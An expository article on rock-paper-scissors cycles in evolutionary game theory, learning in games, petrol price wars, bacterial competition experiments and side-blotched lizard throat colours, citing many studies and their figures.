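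Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *On the stabilizing effect of predators and competitors on ecological communities*, let every species have its own growth rate and every pair its own α and β. All the species persist if the product of the three values of 1 − β is larger than the product of the three values of α − 1, which is Zeeman's condition again. The growth rates cancel out because each appears once in the gains and once in the losses. So making one species breed faster wouldn't prevent near-takeovers that last longer each time.

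Mutation can prevent those near-takeovers. Jaramillo and colleagues let each species turn into the others at a small constant rate. This replenishes whichever species is rare, so the next leader never starts from almost nothing. In their calculations, the lengthening cycles gave way to cycles of a fixed length. If the mutation rate is at least 1/6, the three species settle at equal numbers whatever α and β are.

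A predator can have a similar effect. Hofbauer and Sigmund prove that for any three species whose near-takeovers keep lengthening, a suitable predator would allow all three to persist. Their predator can live on one of the competitors but not on either of the others alone. When that competitor nearly takes over, the predator multiplies and holds it down, so the species being displaced declines more slowly. If the predator disappears, the competitors still beat one another in the same cycle, but the near-takeovers start to lengthen again. In nature, the community would probably end up with a single species, and nobody could predict which one.

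## Players who adjust to what others did

In the populations of the last section, types spread because they earned more, and no individual had to notice what the others did. People who play a game repeatedly can watch one another and choose a reply. Under *best-response play*, a player makes the best reply to the opponent's latest choice. Under *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, a player makes the best reply to the mix of all the opponent's past choices. If the opponent has chosen rock six times and scissors four times, rock earns an average of 0.4 against that record and paper earns 0.2, so the player chooses rock.

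### Games in which adjustment stops

Suppose three drivers choose between a bridge and a tunnel every morning. The bridge takes 10 minutes times the number of cars using it, and the tunnel takes 15 minutes times the number of cars. If all three take the bridge, each needs 30 minutes, so one of them switches to the tunnel and needs only 15. After that, nobody gains by switching, because the two drivers on the bridge need 20 minutes each and any driver who switched would need 30.

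Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1996 why players like these always stop. Adding up every road's trip times with one car, with two cars and so on, up to the number of cars there, gives 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 before the switch and 10 + 20 + 15 = 45 after it. The total falls by 15, exactly the time the switching driver saves. Any other switch also changes the total by exactly the change in that driver's trip time. The negative of this total is a potential function. In *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) define a *potential game* as one with a function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when that player alone changes action.

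Every improving move raises the potential, so no combination of actions can occur twice. A finite game has finitely many combinations (the drivers have eight), so the improving moves must eventually stop. When they do, no player can gain by changing alone, so the final combination is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

The argument requires players to move one at a time. If all three drivers leave the bridge on the same morning, each expecting an empty tunnel, each trip takes 45 minutes. The next morning all three go back to the bridge, and they can alternate like this forever even though the game has a potential function.

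### Averages that settle while play keeps cycling

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors by fictitious play, both starting with rock and keeping their current sign when another would do equally well. They have the same history, so they always make the same choice and draw. After the first rock, they show paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times and paper 12 times, and each later run is three rounds longer than the one before.

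The runs grow more slowly than the total number of rounds, so the average share of each move approaches the equilibrium of one third, even though the players never stop cycling. The 100th run after the opening rock consists of 300 papers, but by its end the players have played 15,151 rounds, of which 34.0% were paper, 33.3% rock and 32.7% scissors. Anyone who noticed the pattern could beat either player almost every time during that run by showing scissors.

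Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a modern proof in which the averages change smoothly. The ceiling is the most Ann could earn per round against Ben's average, and the floor is the least her own average could earn against any reply from Ben. The ceiling is never below the floor, and they are equal only at equilibrium. Each player's average shifts towards that player's current reply, so both the ceiling and the floor move towards what Ann earns when the two current replies are played against each other, and the gap between them shrinks to zero.

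They have the same target only because Ben loses exactly what Ann gains. In other games, the gap need not close.

### Shapley's game

In 1964 Shapley published a game in which even the averages never settle. This is a version with simple numbers, in which the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
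| Bottom | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Outside the diagonal, one player earns 2 and the other earns 1. The player earning 1 can get 2 by switching, which leaves the other with 1. If they start at top and centre, the column player moves to right, the row player moves to middle, and the column player moves to left. After six switches in total, they are back at top and centre.

Under fictitious play, a player switches only once another action would have done as well against the opponent's whole record. If the players start at top and centre, the successive pairs of actions last 1, 3, 9, 24, 63, 162 and 414 rounds. Each run eventually lasts about 2.5 times as long as the one before, so by its end it makes up about 61% of all rounds so far. When a player abandons an action, it accounts for about 85% of that player's past actions. The averages therefore keep swinging from one action to the next and never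 reach the only equilibrium, one third of each action.

The players don't suffer from this. They earn 3 between them in every round, compared with an average of 2 at the equilibrium.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, write that Shapley's result ended a widespread belief that learning explains why people would play a Nash equilibrium. They also discuss how small a game can be and still have a lasting cycle. In a two-player game where one player has only two actions, the averages under fictitious play converge, as Ulrich Berger proved. With three players, two actions each are enough for a lasting cycle. In a game that James Jordan published in 1993, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. If all three start with heads, player 3 switches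 to tails, then player 2, then player 1. They then switch back to heads in the same order, and the cycle repeats.

Something similar happens in a single population playing rock-paper-scissors if, at every moment, a small fraction of its members switch to the best response to the current mix. If the gain from a win is at least as large as the loss from a defeat, the population settles at one third of each sign. (Under the replicator equation, it would keep looping if the two were equal.) If the loss is larger, the population approaches a loop called the *Shapley triangle*. With a gain of 0.55 and a loss of 1, the triangle's corners are mixes of about 54%, 30% and 16%, the same mixes that the long-run averages approached in the last section. At each corner a new sign becomes the best response, and 45% of the population switches to it before the next corner.

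### Splitting a game in two

In 2011, Ozan Candogan and colleagues showed that any finite game is the sum of a potential game and a *harmonic game*. A game is harmonic if, for every combination of actions, the players' gains from all their possible switches add up to zero. In matching pennies, when both coins show heads, the player who wants a match would lose 2 by switching and the other player would gain 2.

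The split resembles that between ratings and a cyclic remainder. Suppose we change matching pennies by paying the matcher a bonus of 3 for showing heads, whatever the other player does. The table lists the four switches that form a loop through the game's outcomes, with the matcher's coin first.

| Switch | Who switches | Gain from the pennies | Gain from the bonus | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
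| Heads, heads → heads, tails | Other player | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Heads, tails → tails, tails | Matcher | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Tails, tails → tails, heads | Other player | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tails, heads → heads, heads | Matcher | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sum | | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Matching pennies is the harmonic part, with the same gain at every step. The bonus is the potential part, and its gains and losses cancel around the loop. With this bonus the cycle stops at heads and tails, because the matcher would lose more by giving up the bonus than it would gain by matching. With a bonus of 1, all four steps would still bring a gain, and the cycle would continue. So a game can have a large harmonic part and still stop cycling.

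Legacci and his co-authors studied games that have only a harmonic part. They began with *exponential weights*, a common learning rule. Each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far, and plays each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its total. If heads would have earned 1 and tails 0, the player shows heads 73% of the time. When the totals change continuously, the probabilities follow the replicator equation. Legacci and his co-authors proved that, from almost every starting point in a harmonic game, players who learn this way keep returning arbitrarily close to where they started.

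Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games*, extended this to a family of rules that favour actions with high total payoffs but penalise committing to them too strongly. Their broader definition of harmonic games lets actions carry different weights and covers every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the actions.

Players can learn well by an ordinary standard without ever approaching an equilibrium. Under exponential weights in continuous time, a player's total earnings fall short of what the best single action would have earned by at most the natural logarithm of the number of actions. With three actions, that is about 1.1 points, however long the game lasts.

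The same rules can do worse when play proceeds in separate rounds, because each adjustment overshoots and the players may end up cycling through best responses forever. Legacci and colleagues added a forward-looking step, in which players respond to an estimate of upcoming payoffs. Play then converges to a Nash equilibrium from any starting point in every harmonic game.

### No rule reaches equilibrium in every game

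A better rule can therefore prevent cycling in a large class of games, but Josef Hofbauer and Jeroen Swinkels proved in 1996 that no reasonable rule can prevent it in every game. They called a rule reasonable if it always moves the population towards a mix that earns more against the current one. The replicator equation and the best-response rule both meet this condition.

Hofbauer and Swinkels constructed families of games that vary with one number, each game having a single, mixed equilibrium. Any reasonable rule that changes continuously with the payoffs fails to lead to the equilibrium for a range of games in such a family, and from a range of starting points in each. For any one game with a single equilibrium, somebody could still design a reasonable rule that always leads there, as Hofbauer and Sigmund point out, but that rule would be made for that game.

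*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) surveys other obstacles that researchers have found and adds a new one. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that if each player knows only their own payoffs and the history of play, no rule is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game, even when the equilibrium is unique.

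Soleymani and colleagues found an obstacle that comes from the shape of the set of equilibria. In their zero-sum game, each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. The *local* equilibria, where neither player can gain at first by moving their numbers slightly, form a closed loop of six edges plus one separate point. No continuous rule can leave players in place at every local equilibrium and steadily draw them in from all other starting points. Such a rule would have to shrink a solid box onto a loop without moving the loop, which is impossible, just as a rubber sheet can't be shrunk onto its own rim without tearing. A rule that uses chance, makes sudden jumps or heads for one chosen equilibrium can avoid the problem.

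### Which cycles last, and how often they arise

If some cycling is unavoidable, it helps to know which cycles players will follow. Biggar and Papadimitriou call a cycle stable if play follows it from a range of starting points, so that a small disturbance doesn't end it. They proved that fictitious play and the replicator equation have the same stable cycles, and they gave a test for these cycles that a computer can run quickly.

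Some cycles are stable whatever the sizes of the payoffs, so no calculation is needed to identify them. In a diagram of the game, an arrow runs from one combination of actions to another whenever a single player would gain by making that change. A cycle with more than four steps is stable if no arrow leads out of it, as in Shapley's and Jordan's games. In a rock-paper-scissors population, by contrast, the sizes of the payoffs determine whether the population spirals in or out.

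Karelas and colleagues asked how often cycles occur when payoffs are random. When two players take turns to respond, play ends either at a stable pair, in which each action is the best response to the other, or in a longer cycle. The number of stable pairs depends heavily on how far the players' interests agree:

| Payoffs | Average number of stable pairs, 10 actions each | Longer cycles |
|---|---|---|
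| Same for both players | 5.3 | Impossible |
| Independent | 1 | Possible |
| Zero-sum | 0.0001 | Possible |

Only about one in 9,200 random zero-sum games of this size has a stable pair, so almost all of them lead the players into a cycle. When payoffs are independent, the average number of cycles, counting stable pairs, grows only like half the natural logarithm of the number of actions, which is about 3.5 for a thousand actions. The longest cycle grows much faster, like the square root of the number of actions.

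Best-response play is a crude model of learning, but Karelas and colleagues cite evidence that its cycles matter for other learning rules. Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and J. Doyne Farmer simulated several rules, including fictitious play and the replicator equation, on random games ranging from zero-sum to common-interest. A game's best-response cycles predicted whether those rules would converge. In large random games with many players, those who move in a fixed rotation rarely reach an equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action, even if one exists, while those who move in random order usually do.

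### People playing rock-paper-scissors

For a long time, experiments with people showed little sign of cycling. In *Testing the TASP* (2009), Cason, Friedman and Hopkins added a fourth option, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. Players choose Dumb half the time in the Nash equilibrium, but it is never the best response, so a population that kept following best responses would stop choosing it. In each of 12 sessions, 12 people played in random pairs for at least 80 periods. In the conditions most favourable to cycling, their average choices fitted the cycling prediction slightly better than the equilibrium, but the choices were noisy and the experimenters found no cycles.

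Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, let groups of eight students adjust their choices continuously for three minutes. Each student played against the average of the group and chose a mixture of rock, paper and scissors by clicking on a triangle, whose colours showed what every mixture would currently earn. In the slow version, a student's mixture took ten seconds to move from one corner of the triangle to another, while in the instant version it moved at once. In other periods, the same students chose in the traditional way, all at the same moment, once every nine seconds.

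The students played games with the same equilibrium, 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, and the same equilibrium payoff of 48. In the stable game, a win paid 30 or 60 points more than a draw, and a loss paid 6 or 12 less. In the unstable game, a win paid 6 or 12 more and a loss paid 30 or 60 less, so best responses lead to a Shapley triangle. A player cycling around that triangle would on average play more paper than in equilibrium and earn about 51.

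| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 50% | 48.0 |
| Average over the Shapley triangle | 24% | 31% | 45% | 51.1 |
| Unstable game, instant | 25% | 32% | 44% | 49.8 |
| Unstable game, slow | 23% | 28% | 49% | 49.1 |
| Stable game, instant | 23% | 27% | 50% | 47.6 |
| Stable game, slow | 24% | 27% | 50% | 48.0 |

The groups cycled, typically about ten times in three minutes in the slow version. In a second unstable game, where the best responses ran in the opposite direction, the groups cycled in that direction too. The cycles were larger in the unstable games than in the stable one, but always smaller than the Shapley triangle. Cason and colleagues attribute the smaller size to mistakes, since people who only roughly choose the best response should follow a smaller loop.

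Surprisingly, the cycles in the stable game persisted, although theory predicted that they would die out. They shrank from period to period, but in the later periods the groups were still circling about 0.1 away from the equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that people changed their choices in large enough steps to keep overshooting.

Cason and colleagues found weak cycles or none when everyone chose simultaneously, and wondered whether cycling depended on continuous play. Other researchers soon disagreed. *Do cycles dissipate when subjects must choose simultaneously?* (2012) applied the same cycle measure to ordinary rock-paper-scissors and found that cycles persist. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrected two mistakes in Cason and colleagues' cycle counts and found significant cycles in all their simultaneous treatments. Xu,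 Zhou and Wang (2013), in *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, found persistent cycles in twelve groups of six and explained them with a model of noisy best responses.

### Groups cycle, individuals mostly don't

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) ran the largest of these experiments, described in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*. They divided 360 students into 60 groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, a computer randomly paired the members of each group, and each student then learned only their own payoff and the two signs shown. A draw paid 1, a defeat paid nothing, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. Equal shares of the three signs are unstable if a win pays less than 2 and stable if it pays more.

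Wang and colleagues discarded one group whose members hardly ever changed their choices. In the others, students played rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, close to the equilibrium. But the groups cycled slowly from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again. The average group completed between 5 and 9 cycles in 300 rounds. In 48 of the 59 groups, the cycle ran in the expected direction, and the prize for winning did not significantly affect its speed.

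Individual students were more likely to repeat a sign than to switch to either one of the other two, and they had no tendency to follow rock with paper and paper with scissors that would explain the cycle. Wang and colleagues calculated that groups would cycle at a speed close to zero if each student's choice depended only on that student's own previous sign, so the cycle must come from the way students reacted to one another.

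Winners usually repeated their sign. When a win paid at least 2, losers tended to switch to the sign that would have beaten their opponent. For example, players who lost with rock against paper tended to switch to scissors, which runs opposite to the group's cycle.

A simplified version of this rule shows how the two are connected. Suppose winners and drawers always stay, losers always switch to what would have won, and a large group starts with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Many scissors players meet rock, lose and switch to paper, while fewer paper players lose, because scissors is less common than rock. After one round the group has 44% rock, 31% paper and 25% scissors, and after three rounds paper is the most common sign. In a large group that followed the rule exactly, these swings would soon fade. In a group of six, chance pairings and changes of mind keep starting new ones.

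Wang and colleagues put the students' actual rates of staying and switching into a model of this kind. It predicted cycling speeds close to the observed ones for every size of prize:

| Payoff for a win | 1.1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laps per 100 rounds, observed | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Laps per 100 rounds, predicted | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Reacting to wins and defeats can also raise players' payoffs. When a win pays more than 2, a win and a defeat together earn more than two draws, so a group earns more if its members draw less often than they would by chance. Wang and colleagues found reaction rules that would earn up to about 10% more than the equilibrium mixture when the prize is large. The students earned slightly more than the equilibrium payoff in all five conditions.

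Cycles also appear in games with more options. *Human Social Cycling Spectrum* (Wang and Yao, 2021) reanalysed six experiments on a zero-sum game that Barry O'Neill introduced in 1987, in which each player has four actions. O'Neill's experiment became a standard example of people playing in equilibrium proportions. Wang and Yao found cycles in the same kind of data and compared the cycles' strengths for different pairs of actions with predictions from the replicator equation.

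### Price wars

Competing sellers can also cycle through prices in response to one another, as the economist Francis Edgeworth argued in the late nineteenth century. Suppose two petrol stations serve 100 drivers a day. Every driver buys the same amount and will pay up to 20 pence a litre above the stations' costs, and each station can serve at most 70 drivers. The cheaper station serves 70 drivers and the more expensive one serves the remaining 30.

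If one station charges 20 pence above cost, the other does best to charge 19. The first then cuts to 18, and so on. Each cut lowers the profit per litre but wins 40 more drivers. Once one station charges 9, the other would earn 70 × 8 = 560 by charging 8, but 30 × 20 = 600 by charging 20 and serving only the 30 remaining drivers. So it goes back to 20, its rival cuts to 19, and the price war starts again, and no pair of prices is stable.

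These stations respond only to the latest price. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole studied two firms that take turns setting prices and plan ahead. They found that prices can still cycle in equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by behaving differently. The firms undercut each other until there is no profit left. Both would then like prices to rise, but whichever firm raises its price first loses customers until the other follows, so each waits for the other and raises its price only with some probability. The model also has equilibria in which the price stays constant, so it does not predict cycles in every market.

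Petrol prices in some cities follow this pattern closely. In *Edgeworth Price Cycles*, Michael Noel (2007) recorded prices at 22 Toronto stations every twelve hours for 131 days. Prices jumped quickly and then fell in small steps. Large companies usually led the increases, and small independent sellers did more of the undercutting.

In Perth, Australia, a law made gas stations set their prices simultaneously and only once a day. Zhongmin Wang (2009), in *(Mixed) Strategy in Oligopoly Pricing*, found that Maskin and Tirole's cycle described prices well before the law and under it. Under the law, the companies seemed to choose at random when to lead an increase, as firms in the model do at the bottom of the cycle.

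Prices can cycle regularly even when sellers aren't competing hard. *Learning to Coordinate* (David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, 2019) examined 15 years of prices from every petrol station in Perth. Over about three years, the dominant companies used price leadership and experiments with their own prices to teach one another when to raise prices and how fast to cut them. Prices kept cycling, but the companies' profit margins grew.

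## How chance ends cycles and local competition preserves them

In the replicator equation, a type's share can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. In a real population, a type can be reduced to one individual, and if that individual dies without offspring, the type is gone. A rock-paper-scissors cycle that never ends in the equation can therefore end in any finite population.

Losing one type ends the cycle. If paper dies out, nothing left beats rock, so rock replaces the remaining scissors. The survivor is always the type that was beaten by the first type to die out.

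### How long a balanced cycle lasts

In *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006) worked out how long chance takes to end a cycle in the simplest case. In a population of *N* individuals, two meet at random, and if their types differ, the loser becomes a copy of the winner, so one type gains the member that the other loses. If *N* were infinite, the population would repeat the same loop forever, and the product of the three types' shares would stay constant.

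When a population is finite, each win moves it to a slightly different loop, and nothing pulls it back. Suppose there are 110 rocks, 100 scissors and 90 papers, so the product of the three numbers is 990,000.

| Next win | Chance | Change in the product |
|---|---|---|
| Rock beats scissors | 37% | −990 |
| Scissors beat paper | 30% | −1,210 |
| Paper beats rock | 33% | +1,900 |

On average, the product falls by about 99. A similar calculation for any other numbers shows that the average product shrinks by a fraction 3/*N* every time each individual has had one more meeting on average. That is 1% in a population of 300 and 0.1% in a population of 3,000. When the product reaches zero, at least one type is missing.

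Reichenbach and colleagues treated the population's distance from equal shares as a random walk that ends when a type disappears. In a population of *N* individuals that starts with equal shares, the first extinction comes after about 0.62*N* time units on average. Their formula implies that about five populations in six have lost a type by time *N*, and nearly all by 2*N*. Simulations with 100, 200 and 500 individuals gave the same extinction curve when time was divided by *N*.

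When the types have nearly equal shares, one cycle takes about 11 time units, and cycles with larger swings take longer. A population of 1,000 therefore completes at most about 57 cycles before it loses a type, and a population of 100 completes about six.

The equations of the classic predator-prey model also keep one quantity constant. *Extinction in Lotka-Volterra model* (2009) calls this "accidental" because it depends on the exact form of the equations. In a finite population, random births and deaths gradually change that quantity until the predators or the prey die out. The average time to extinction grows as a power of the population sizes.

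### When wins and losses don't balance

If a win gains more than a defeat loses, chance can still eliminate a type, but only through a run of bad luck long enough to overcome the pull towards the stable mixture. Such runs become exponentially rarer as the population grows. *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010) describes the resulting extinction times in large populations as extremely long.

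If a win gains less than a defeat loses, each near-takeover pushes the other types closer to zero, until chance eliminates one. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.55 and a loss of 1, scissors fell to 1 in 285,000 during rock's first near-takeover, so a population of 100,000 would probably have lost its scissors by then. A population of a billion would still have scissors, but rock would fall to 1 in 8 billion during paper's near-takeover. That near-takeover ends only 23 units later, so making the population 10,000 times larger delays extinction by only that long.

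| Stakes | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|
| Gain above loss | Grows exponentially with *N* |
| Gain equal to loss | Grows in proportion to *N* |
| Gain below loss | Grows with the logarithm of *N* |

If a population of 100 in the top row typically lasted 1,000 time units, one of 200 would last roughly a million. In the middle row, doubling the population only doubles the time.

### Three strains in a flask and on a plate

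In these models, any individual can meet any other. In 2002 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues used three strains of *E. coli* to test what happens when bacteria can meet only their neighbours.

The first strain produces a colicin, a toxin that kills related bacteria, and is immune to it. The second is sensitive to the toxin, and the third is resistant. The toxin producer kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance changes membrane proteins that bacteria also use to take in food. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin producer, because the producer has to carry and copy the genes for the toxin. When the strains were grown in pairs in liquid for a day, the resistant strain doubled 0.59 times as often as the sensitive strain and 1.9 times as often as the toxin producer.

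Kerr's team kept the three strains together for a week, or about 66 bacterial generations, and moved a sample to fresh food every 24 hours. They ran three replicates of each treatment.

| Environment | Daily transfer | Result within the week |
|---|---|---|
| Shaken flask | A drop of the mixed liquid | Only the resistant strain remained detectable |
| Undisturbed plate | One press on velvet, which kept each strain in its place | All three strains stayed common |
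| Mixed plate | Several presses on velvet at different angles | Only the resistant strain remained detectable |

The bacteria on the mixed plate grew on the same solid surface as those on the undisturbed plate, and only the mixing was different, so the difference between liquid and solid food can't explain why two strains disappeared.

In the flask, the toxin producers killed the sensitive bacteria everywhere. The resistant strain then replaced the toxin producers, because the only strain that could outgrow it was gone. This fits the rule that when the first competitor dies out, the one it used to beat takes over.

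Reichenbach and colleagues saw a qualitative match between the flask experiment and their model, but chance in a balanced cycle can't explain how quickly the sensitive strain vanished. A flask holds billions of bacteria, so a balanced cycle would last for billions of units of time. The strain vanished within days, which suggests that the toxin killed much faster than the other two strains could outgrow their victims. In the team's own computer model, the strains never coexisted under thorough mixing at any of the settings they tried.

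### How clumps chase one another

On the undisturbed plate, each strain lived in clumps and competed with the others only where clumps met. Daily photographs show toxin producers advancing into clumps of sensitive bacteria and resistant bacteria advancing into clumps of toxin producers. The photographs couldn't show sensitive bacteria advancing on resistant ones, because the two grow to similar densities and look alike. But the sensitive strain's numbers held up despite its losses to toxin producers, so it must have been gaining ground elsewhere.

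A clump that advances on one side is usually retreating on another. A type can disappear from one part of the plate while surviving elsewhere, then return when a neighbouring clump of the same type spreads back in. Different places are at different stages of the cycle, so the swings in each type's numbers partly cancel out across the whole plate.

Kerr's team ended the experiment after a week because some sensitive bacteria had mutated into new resistant ones. In their much longer simulation, on a grid of 250 by 250 sites where cells interacted only with their eight nearest neighbours, the three strains often lasted for 10,000 complete turnovers of the population. But the strains could fail to coexist, even with purely local competition, if the disadvantage of being resistant or producing toxin was too large or too small.

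Local competition can also fail to preserve a cycle if the strains start out mixed together. *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions* describes a colony that spread outward from a single droplet containing equal numbers of a toxin-producing, a sensitive and a resistant strain. Although the strains formed a cycle, the sensitive one died out, and the other two divided the colony's edge into separate sectors. The toxin killed sensitive bacteria even at long distances from its producers. In Kerr's experiment, the strains had started in separate droplets and could form clumps before they competed.

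The evidence from living hosts is less settled. The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reports that Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley found signs of the same cycle among *E. coli* in the intestines of mice, but that other researchers were not yet convinced.

### The mobility threshold

Animals and bacteria also mix a population by moving around. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, simulated a grid in which each site is empty or holds one individual. Individuals kill neighbours of the type they beat, reproduce into adjacent empty sites and swap places with neighbours.

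If individuals seldom move, the three types form rotating spirals, in which bands of rock, paper and scissors follow one another outward. Faster movement makes the spirals larger. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), a review of such models, explains that the spirals outgrow the habitat above a critical mobility. The habitat then behaves like one well-mixed population, and a single type takes over.

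Reichenbach and colleagues measured mobility as roughly the fraction of the habitat one individual explores per unit of time. When killing and reproduction proceed at the same rate, the threshold is about 0.00045 of the habitat. The change is sharp, so a small increase in mobility near the threshold can reduce the number of surviving types from three to one.

The threshold depends on the size of the habitat, so a population can cross it without moving any faster. At a mobility of 0.0002, all three types should survive. If the same population had only a quarter of the area, each individual would explore four times as large a fraction of it, raising the mobility to 0.0008, which is above the threshold.

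A well-mixed cycle can end without chance. Feldager, Mitarai and Ohta (2016), in *Deterministic extinction by mixing in cyclically competing species*, studied types that compete with their neighbours around a ring while individuals also move to distant places at a steady rate. With infinitely fast mixing, the equations give the familiar repeating loops. With fast but finite mixing, types die out even though the model has no randomness, and this happens with any number of types from three upwards.

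### Survival of the weakest

So far in the balanced model, each type has beaten its victim at the same speed. If rock beats scissors only half as quickly and the other two speeds stay the same, the mixture at the centre of the loops changes from one third of each type to 40% rock, 40% scissors and 20% paper, so rock becomes more common even though it is weaker.

This happens because each type's share is proportional to the speed of the contest between the other two. When rock kills scissors more slowly, more scissors survive and destroy more paper. Rock gains too, because paper is the only type that threatens it.

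Chance then tends to favour the weakest type, here rock. Paper is the rarest, so it is the most likely to disappear first, and rock then slowly replaces scissors. Marcus Frean and Edward Abraham called this the "survival of the weakest" in 2001. They also pointed out that natural selection within each type favours stronger competitors. A rock that wins faster leaves more offspring than other rocks, even though rock as a whole becomes rarer when all rocks win faster.

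In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020) tested the idea with three engineered strains of *E. coli*, called Red, Green and Blue. Each strain produced a different toxin. It was immune to its own toxin and to the toxin of the strain it was supposed to beat, so Red killed Green, Green killed Blue, and Blue killed Red.

The strains grew at similar speeds, so the difference between them lay in their toxins. In paired contests on plates, Red eliminated Green in less than five days, Green eliminated Blue in six, and Blue eliminated Red in seven. Blue therefore had the weakest toxin. When all three strains started together in equal numbers, Blue took over in nearly every trial.

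Blue might have won because it was the weakest strain or because it killed Red, the strongest. To find out which, Liao and colleagues swapped the extra immunities, which reversed the cycle without changing the strength of the toxins. Green now killed Red, so Green should have won if killing the strongest strain decided the outcome. But Blue won again, because its weak toxin let its new victim, Green, spread quickly and eliminate Red. Blue then slowly eliminated Green.

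The team ran the reversed contest only once at each of two starting densities, but their computer simulations, with toxin strengths taken from separate tests, had predicted the same winner. The simulations also show that the weakest strain doesn't always win:

- If the middle toxin is nearly as strong as the strongest, the weakest strain wins.
- If the middle toxin is well between the other two, all three strains may coexist.
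- If the middle toxin is nearly as weak as the weakest, the strain that makes it is the most likely winner.

The strongest strain never won when the strains started in grids or stripes, but it could win when they started in concentric rings with the strongest in the centre, where the weakest could not reach it.

One of the five plates on which the team spread the strains at random behaved differently. A small patch of Green survived Red's first attack when Blue had covered almost everything else. Green then spread into Blue's territory, Red spread into Green's, and all three were still there when the experiment ended after 30 days. That is over four times as long as Kerr's experiment, but it happened on a single plate and depended on that patch surviving by chance.

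### Three kinds of male lizard

The best-known example in animals is the side-blotched lizard, *Uta stansburiana*, which the biologist Barry Sinervo studied in the hills of central California. In the breeding season, males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and males of each colour try to win mates in a different way.

| Throat | How the male finds mates | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Fights for a large territory with as many as six females | Blue, by taking its females | Yellow |
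| Blue | Guards one or two females and cooperates with other blue males | Yellow, by chasing it away | Orange |
| Yellow | Holds no territory and mates secretly with other males' females | Orange, which can't watch so many females | Blue |

Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, estimated from field data how successful each type of male was against the others. Each type could spread when it was rare and one of its rivals was common, but was vulnerable to another type once it became common. Their model predicted that the shares of the three types would oscillate, and they did so over six years in the field. According to The New York Times (2026), orange males were the most common for a year or two, then yellow, then blue, then orange again.

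Six years covers little more than one cycle, so those data can't show whether the cycle lasts. Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, used annual counts of the same population from 1990 to 2013. They also used data from three experimental populations, which Sinervo's group had founded on separate rocky outcrops in 1999 with different mixtures of colours. The table gives the estimated shares of the colour variants that the founders carried, and the mixture at which Friedman and colleagues estimate the population would settle in average conditions.

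| Population | Orange | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded with mostly orange | 52% | 16% | 32% |
| Founded with mostly blue | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| Founded with mostly yellow | 26% | 18% | 56% |
| Estimated stable mixture | 38% | 40% | 22% |

The long record covers about five cycles of four or five years each. In the estimated payoffs, yellow does best against orange, blue against yellow and orange against blue, as in the original study. But each type also does worst against its own kind, which pulls the population strongly towards the stable mixture. If weather and density stayed constant, even a very lopsided population would reach that mixture and stop cycling within five to eight years.

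Friedman and colleagues attribute the continuing oscillations to the weather and to changes in population density. Hot and cool summers affect the types differently, so the mixture towards which the population is moving changes every year, and the population never reaches it. The experimental populations support this account. They started at different stages of the cycle, but within ten generations they were cycling roughly in step with the original population, as expected if the same weather affected them all. The evidence for the details is weaker, because the full model estimates more than twenty effects from a few dozen yearly changes.

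### One gene, two variants, three colours

Sinervo and Lively, and later Friedman and colleagues, assumed that each colour has its own inherited variant. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found only two variants. Orange and blue males differ in a stretch of DNA that controls the gene *SPR*, which helps make both pigments and chemical messengers in the brain. All 44 orange males they tested had two copies of the orange variant, and 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of the blue variant.

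Corl and colleagues found no third variant for yellow. Of 20 yellow males, 16 carried the blue variant, and the other four were unusually small and may not have finished developing their colour. They propose that a male with the blue variant turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he doesn't. Earlier field studies had seen some yellow males turn blue late in the season, usually when a territory became free.

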